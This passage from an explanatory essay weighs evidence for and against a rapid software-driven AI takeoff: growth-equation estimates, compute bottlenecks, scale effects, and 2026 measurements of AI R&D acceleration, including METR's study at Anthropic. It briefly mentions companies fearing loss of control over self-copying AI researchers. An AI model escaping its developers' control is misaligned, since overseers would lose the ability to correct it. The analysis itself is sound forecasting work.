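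Its median r of 1.2 starts from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4. Counting new abilities doubles this to 2.8, and improvements after the main training run raise it to 4. It then falls to 3 because there are no extra chips for experiments, to 1.7 because there are no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because researchers will use up some easy ideas before full automation. Each step is a judgement call, and slightly more pessimistic choices at two or three of them would put r below 1.

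The upper limit on efficiency gains is even more speculative. Forethought compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning, which it puts at about 10^24 operations. If the first AI able to automate all the research takes 10^28, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, and software could in principle catch up. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 factors of ten for ways to beat the brain, such as better-chosen study material and far more of it. In total, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. The largest recorded gain Forethought found was about 100-fold over three years, for the language model GPT-2.

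In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away, r drops to 1 a sixth of the way there, when training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. Progress then begins to slow.

Forethought puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. Within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from chips and software together. Forethought attributes half of those gains to software, so six years' worth of software progress in its simulation counts as three years of AI progress.

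The 60% depends less on acceleration than it might seem. Even without further acceleration, a company at the median speed-up of 8 would make eight years of software progress in a year, equivalent to four years of overall progress. Ten years of progress is much harder to reach. According to Forethought, it requires a distant ceiling and an r that stays favourable until software nears that ceiling.

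Three years of AI progress in one year would probably qualify as a hard takeoff, though it would be much slower than the weeks or hours of Yudkowsky's original FOOM. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT. Forethought expects that a similar jump from AI that already matches the best human researchers would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad fields.

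When Forethought allowed for retraining in the model, the chance of three years' progress barely changed. In a version where AI gradually sped up research before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress rose to about 32%, partly because that version also assumed a higher r and a more distant ceiling. The model doesn't account for a new kind of AI that makes past trends irrelevant, or for current methods reaching their limits soon after full automation. Forethought calls it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers.

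### Can anything grow faster than exponentially?

Some critics reject accelerating growth altogether. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. He saw no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to be different.

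Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population and economic output have both grown faster than exponentially. Over the long run, population growth rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The growth equation also gives a theoretical reason, since growth is faster than exponential whenever r is above 1.

Human population growth shows that faster-than-exponential growth can happen, but also that it can stop long before any physical limit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a well-known model from 1960 that extended the accelerating curve and reached an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. It slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children. A company that wants more AI researchers has no such reason to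 stop copying them, though it might stop for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of them.

A hard takeoff doesn't need faster-than-exponential growth, because a constant doubling time of one month would be enough. Felten replies in his next post that even fast exponential growth needn't transform anything. He notes that computing power has grown roughly ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. His best evidence is computer chess, where the strength of the top programs rose in a straight line for over 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines works the same way, he argues, intelligence would grow in proportion to T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

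In the growth equation, with λ at 1, straight-line growth in A requires a β of 2 and therefore an r of 0.5. Felten's suggestion amounts to an r slightly above that. This is lower than every central estimate in the table, including the one for chess, though it lies inside two of the ranges. Felten says nobody can know for sure whether machine design is like chess, but he thinks advocates of a hard takeoff have to show that it isn't.

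### Harder ideas and linear gains

Thorstad, a philosopher, grants that AI might reach human level and doubts only that it would then improve so fast. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish get caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Similarly, keeping Moore's law going for computer chips from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

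Ideas do get harder to find, but the growth equation already includes this. β describes how quickly it happens, and r compares that with how much research the improved software can do. Thorstad's chip example has a very high r, around 5. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21 times over those 43 years, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only about four doublings. This didn't lead to an explosion because better chips don't design their successors by themselves, and because making them takes factories.

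Thorstad also notes that some models of explosive growth include diminishing returns. His stronger point is that evidence from one stretch of research can't show that high returns will last over many rounds of self-improvement. The computer-vision estimate, for example, covers about ten years in which efficiency doubled every nine months, or roughly 13 doublings. Forethought's median estimate of the ceiling is about 37 doublings away. Nobody has measured r that far out. If it fell below 1 after the first few doublings, Thorstad would be right about sustained acceleration, although the initial jump from automation would still have happened.

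He also argues that exponential growth in hardware has produced roughly linear gains in performance. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly compared with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

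How slow these gains look depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead always means an expected score of about 64%. Every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale measures how much more research a better system can do, which is the quantity used in the growth equation.

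The AI researcher François Chollet takes the argument about linear gains furthest. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he writes that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless people gave it exponentially growing computing resources, and that even then its progress might be only linear. This comes close to saying that a hard takeoff depends on hardware growth. He bases his argument on the history of science, where the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

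But we can't tell from exponential inputs and straight-line progress whether r is above or below 1. If research effort grows exponentially, the growth equation gives steady exponential growth in A for any r, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a slope that depends on r. Chollet's conclusion also requires that better software adds little to the AI's own research effort. If doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, the AI increases its own research effort as it improves. Its progress would then still slow down if r is below 1, as he predicts, but would speed up without any new chips if r is above 1.

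The linear-gains argument is a reason to think a hard takeoff is harder to reach, because a 32-fold improvement in software may be a much smaller improvement in what AI can do. Forethought partly avoids this problem by measuring gains in years of recent AI progress. Progress in those years also came from exponential growth in chips and software, so the measure already includes any diminishing returns. It is still uncertain whether each doubling will keep adding as much ability as it has so far.

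## Would research stall without more chips for experiments?

The growth equation treats research as thinking alone, but AI research also needs experiments. Reliably testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips. In the earlier example, a company's research labour jumped from 1,000 people to the equivalent of 12,500. If its chips can run 2,000 experiments at once, there were two experiments per researcher before the jump, but afterwards about six researchers have to share each one.

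Tom Davidson, who estimated r with Eth, sets out this argument for hardware dependence in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) before trying to answer it. AI researchers could use the chips more carefully, but once they had removed all the waste, adding more researchers would only lengthen the queue for chips. Each new improvement would also take more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed set of chips, progress would then slow no matter how many AIs worked on it.

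### How high is the ceiling?

Economists make the argument precise with a formula for combining two inputs:

R = [w · E^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the research effort in the growth equation, E is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, human or artificial, and w is the weight of experiments, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily E and L can replace each other. If σ is near 0, a company needs the two in nearly fixed proportion, the way a taxi firm needs a car for every driver on shift. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = E^w · L^(1−w).

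When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If the chips stay at their starting level of 1, research effort can never exceed w^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour grows and the number of chips stays fixed.

| σ (equal weights) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
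|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The value of σ doesn't matter much for a tenfold increase in labour, but for a thousandfold increase it determines whether the pace of research doubles or is multiplied by 17 or more.

At a σ of 0.7, a company could make at most about five years of software progress in its first year. By Forethought's reckoning, this would equal two and a half years of overall progress, a little less than the three that would probably count as a hard takeoff. The median speed-up of 8 in Forethought's simulation would require a σ above 0.75. Once a company was close to its ceiling, it could raise research effort much further only by getting more chips, and doubling its chips would double that effort.

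Equal weights may also make the ceilings too high. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. They treat this share as a guide to w, because a company that spends efficiently will spend more on the input that contributes more. If w is two-thirds, the ceilings for σ of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 fall to 1.5, 2.6 and 38.

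The need for experiments also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what it becomes when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, r still has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r · (1 − w) has to be above 1, because only the labour part of the formula grows.
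- If σ is below 1, acceleration can't continue indefinitely unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

With σ at 1 and w at two-thirds, r would have to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. Forethought made a much smaller correction for the missing chips, lowering its figure from 4 to 3. If it had divided the 4 by three, its median r would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

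Even if σ is below 1, research could accelerate for a while before it nears the ceiling. A hard takeoff takes only about a year, so a temporary acceleration might be enough to produce one if σ is 0.9, but probably not if it is 0.5.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. One study estimated it at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and researchers at Epoch AI argued that a similar value would end a software-driven takeoff before efficiency improved tenfold. Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure σ inside AI companies.

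They looked at what the companies bought as prices changed. If a company minimises its costs, the formula implies that

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

When the price of compute halves relative to wages, the company should use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. The larger this increase, the more easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Eleven of the observations are for DeepMind. The staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. For wages, Whitfill and Wu divided the staff costs in DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements by the number of staff, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.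 They based the price of compute on what cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

No company published its research compute for all these years, so Whitfill and Wu estimated training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

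They then estimated σ in two ways. The baseline uses research compute as the input. The other version uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

| Data used | σ for research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
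| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With the full data, the standard errors are 0.34 for the baseline estimate and 0.18 for the near-frontier estimate. They rise to 0.66 and 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the near-frontier estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, the baseline estimate implies no ceiling on research, while the near-frontier estimate implies that a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

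The answers are opposite because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. The companies bought so much more compute that it took up a growing share of their spending, as happens when one input can easily replace another. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The companies paid for them anyway instead of replacing them with more researchers, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

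Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks similar, but pricing compute differently moved the baseline from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more serious problem. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Because that number is the input whose importance is being measured, the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

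The ratio of research compute to training compute, one third, was probably far too low for 2024. In Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which would make the ratio about nine. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect σ, because it would only change the constant in the equation, but nobody knows whether the error was stable.

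Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive and suggest better ways to measure σ. An AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to vary the number of AI agents instead of people, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until a company does something like this, modellers have to guess σ or leave it out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

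### Could AI researchers do more with the same chips?

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually hold research back, but thinks this would happen late. Estimates from other industries correspond to an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) of about 0.45 to 0.87. He thinks the most likely range for AI research is about 0.83 to 1. If compute and labor have equal weights, the limit on how much extra labor alone could speed up research is then at least 32-fold.

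Some of his reasons are doubts that a σ estimated from factories applies to AI research. In the factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually changed by about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also tend to cover short periods, and σ is closer to 1 over longer ones, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in weeks. These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they don't show that the true value is higher. If nobody has tested the formula beyond a twofold change, the real ceiling could also be lower than the formula implies. And inventing methods that need fewer chips may itself require experiments.

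Davidson also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's software progress less than tenfold. If he is right, σ can't be below about 0.77. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, while a washing machine factory has few similar opportunities. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, better researchers alone could exceed the fivefold ceiling that a σ of 0.7 puts on any number of ordinary ones. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

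Choosing experiments better would help, but the gain is limited. If only one in ten of a company's experiments teaches it anything useful, perfect selection would make its chips ten times as productive, and then there would be no useless experiments left to avoid.

Davidson's best argument is that software progress reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. This removes the ceiling, and acceleration again requires only that r be above 1.

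This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay useful. When algorithms improve, the best model a company can train improves too, and testing an idea on a model near this new frontier takes as many chips as before. If research needs experiments of that kind, efficiency gains don't let a company run more of them, so the number of chips still limits research.

Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't require near-frontier experiments in fixed proportion. It is weaker evidence that these experiments don't matter, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for the loss.

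He adds that AI companies can improve their models in many ways, including by building better tools around a finished model, and that only one of these has to work without compute-heavy experiments. Cunningham and colleagues explain how the gains from such a method could be limited. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's compute use would make training only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

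Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, that is more than ten years of software progress. A gain of only about 700-fold would equal six years of software progress, or three years of overall AI progress. A takeoff could therefore be hard without meeting his definition, so his figure is too low as an estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff on fixed chips.

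Whitfill and Cunningham were similarly undecided in a July 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems. They list several shortages that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including experiments, training compute and data. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Do discoveries on small models carry over to large ones?

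If researchers can test ideas on small models, they can run many experiments with a fixed stock of chips. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable ideas are the hardest to test on small models. He and his colleagues sorted improvements to language models into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help models of every size, while compute-dependent ones help mainly large models and may do nothing for small ones, or even harm them.

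Josephson's group tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a ninth of the original size. Three compute-independent improvements together cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5. By comparison, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. His classification relies partly on other people's papers, because his group tested only one small model size.

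Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested models of different sizes to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The well-known improvements they removed from a small model accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With others from the literature added, the total was still below a hundredfold.

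Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extending this trend to about 10^22 operations, roughly the amount used to train a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain at that scale. They attributed another 3.7-fold gain to "Chinchilla" scaling, a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the roughly 3,360-fold total gain that they could reconstruct.

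How much the transformer contributed is still uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited it with only a sevenfold gain, about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Their study also leaves out reasoning models and recent advances in reinforcement learning.

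If they are right, some of the recorded progress in algorithms came from hardware growth. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the size of the training run, even if nobody invents anything new. This kind of progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, so estimates of r that include it are too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware.

But a company that already had a huge cluster wouldn't need a bigger one to benefit from the next such invention. If someone in 2012 had owned a 2023 cluster, inventing the transformer would have given them the whole 352-fold gain at once. Scale-dependent gains are a problem for a takeoff on fixed chips mainly if researchers can't recognise them in small experiments.

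The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show what will work at scale. The transformer is an encouraging case. Its advantage was already about eightfold in the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, although their modern version includes some later improvements. The advantage also clearly grew with scale. A researcher with a few small models could have noticed both the advantage and its growth.

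Chinchilla scaling is a discouraging case because it corrected a mistake that came partly from studying models that were too small. Developers had been following a rule from 2020 that put too much computation into larger models and too little into training text. Josephson gives another example, multi-query attention, which is a technique that saves memory. It seemed unimportant in 2019, when researchers tested it mostly on small models that had memory to spare, but it became valuable as models grew.

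Davidson and Josephson disagree less than they seem to. Josephson thinks medium-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of H100s, probably give leading companies enough information to spot promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier-scale runs. A company could keep running these experiments if chip production froze. If OpenAI used half of its estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents for them, it could run about 8,500 at once, with 100 chips each. That would be plenty for a few thousand researchers, but several hundred thousand AI researchers would have to queue.

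The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown how much a lab can do with fewer chips. The final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But these figures leave out the experiments that came before each final run, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

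### Delays that more chips might not remove

Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, and can shorten a single run to some extent. But if each step depends on the result of the last one, a year has room for only 52 steps that take a week each, or six training runs that take two months each.

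Data could be another bottleneck. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (published in Transformer) that AI research depends on skills nobody has fully written down. These include judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data and longer to learn how to use it. He expects such delays to stretch a takeoff by several years.

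Davidson answers that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so far more efficient learning must be possible, and he expects AI researchers to find a way to achieve it quickly. AI systems can also generate their own training data in fields where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as mathematics and much of programming.

His answer works better for writing efficient code than for research judgement, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good. It also works less well for skills that few people have. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training AI, says his work on defending models against malicious instructions depends on a small number of top experts. More chips would help AI companies produce synthetic data, which by some guesses already uses about 20% of their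 compute, but wouldn't increase the number of experts McIntyre can hire.

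## What do the measurements of 2026 show?

The estimates of r and σ mostly come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of it for economists and outside evaluators to study the feedback loop itself. Two papers from that autumn calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to speed up on a fixed stock of chips, and one investigation measured how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

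### How strong does the loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three steps. More research produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the result when the cause rises by 1%. On a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating by itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

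return to research × effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research > 1

The return to research is r in the growth equation, which assumes that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research AI can do. The other two elasticities replace this assumption with quantities a company could measure.

For capability, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. The calibration then goes as follows:

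- The return to research is about 1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while staff numbers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled too.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and the paper assumes that more efficient algorithms have the same effect. One extra point therefore takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
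- The effect of capability on research is unknown, so the paper calculates the value it would need, which is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15.

A company would therefore reach self-sustaining acceleration if a model one ECI point better raised its research productivity by about 15%. With a return of 1, a 15% gain in efficiency makes further improvements harder to find, so the company needs 15% more research effort to keep up its pace. The same gain makes its AI one point better. If the better AI raises research productivity by more than 15%, the pace increases.

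Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

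The 9% average is probably too high. According to the paper, the engineers' answers are very likely overestimates, and an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't quadruple research, which also needs chips. But the average hides a trend. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

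Their paper also gives a second, much lower estimate of the missing elasticity. It again uses a budget share as a guide, this time the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and combines it with how much more a better model can do. Older research by Epoch AI implies that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 16–35% more copies. If a tenth of the budget goes to running AI researchers, one extra point raises research effort by only 1.5–3%, so the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Even with half the budget, only the top of the range would reach the 15% needed.

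The technologist Ramez Naam, a sceptic, also thinks the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger. The calculation above doesn't prove him right, because companies have published almost nothing about the budget share, and the figure for copies combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of AI. The two methods give results that differ by a factor of three to six, so nobody yet knows the strength of this step to within a factor of three.

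### How fast are algorithms improving?

The return to research is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The lowest two come from Gundlach's group, which studied small models and frontier models, and the highest comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while others cover the whole process of making a model, including later training. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each estimate, with the rest of the calibration unchanged.

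| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (2025) | 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, frontier models (2025) | 2.5× | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining (2024), used in the calibration | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whole process (2025) | 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| Whole process (2026) | 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated 9% is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration if algorithms improve tenfold a year, but only half of what is needed if they improve 2.5-fold. The calibration's reassuring result therefore depends on choosing an improvement rate from the middle of the list.

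The growth of research effort matters just as much. The calibration assumes that effort triples each year, but AI assistants have recently added a lot of effort that isn't counted in staff numbers. If effort were growing fivefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the return would fall to about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 22%.

These numbers are also hard to apply to a freeze on chips, because the calibration treats better algorithms as a perfect substitute for more training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In that case, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips, however good its AI researchers are.

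This extreme case is unlikely to be exactly right, but Gundlach's evidence that efficiency gains grow with scale gives it some support. The appendix also suggests an explanation for that pattern that is more favorable to a software-driven takeoff. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected clusters to keep growing. With a fixed cluster, they would have had a reason to look for different ones.

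### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI, begins by identifying a flaw in the usual growth equation. The equation adds researchers together, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks, none of which can fully replace another.

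AI progress helps research by raising two things a company needs: capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

Suppose efficiency improves without limit but capability doesn't. The tasks that only people can do then hold everything else back. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can rise by at most a factor of

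(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace compute. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, an AI that can do half the tasks increases research output at most about sixfold, and one that can do 90% of them, about 370-fold.

Suppose capability improves but efficiency doesn't. A company has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 1,000 more. Even if its AI learns to do every task, the company's research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 people, because the chips can still do the work of only 1,000 people, spread over more tasks.

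Each of the two has its own return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, what doubles is the ceiling set by the tasks only humans can do. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above 1. This doesn't require AI to ever take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The calculation assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, so that each doubling of the horizon removes a predictable part of the work that only people can do. The efficiency figure comes from earlier studies of algorithmic progress.

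| | Central estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both central estimates meet the condition, though the one for efficiency barely does. Tadepalli then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and 49% of the runs produced a software intelligence explosion.

The 49% is the share of plausible inputs for which this particular model accelerates, not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out training compute and experimental compute, so none of the draws can include a shortage of experiments that might hold back research. It also assumes that both kinds of progress keep responding to research in the same way at every level of technology. Because it defines an explosion by what eventually happens, a draw counts even if the acceleration is far too slow for a hard takeoff.

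The simulation is more useful for showing which input matters most, which is the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. The same rate also determines the result in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. A threshold missed by a few percentage points and a return of 1.07 are both close to the borderline, and the data can't show which side AI research is on.

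### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The two papers rely mostly on public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, also uses Anthropic's private records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic did not pay them but supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

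The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's main findings and its description of its access to Anthropic. METR's investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that their access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models was limited.

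METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

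METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI alone would have raised it by about 70%. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. METR also heard that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

Anthropic employees report large productivity gains from AI, but their reports are weak evidence. *The Indian Express* reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, on average, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come partly from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered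 them very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the whole company's.

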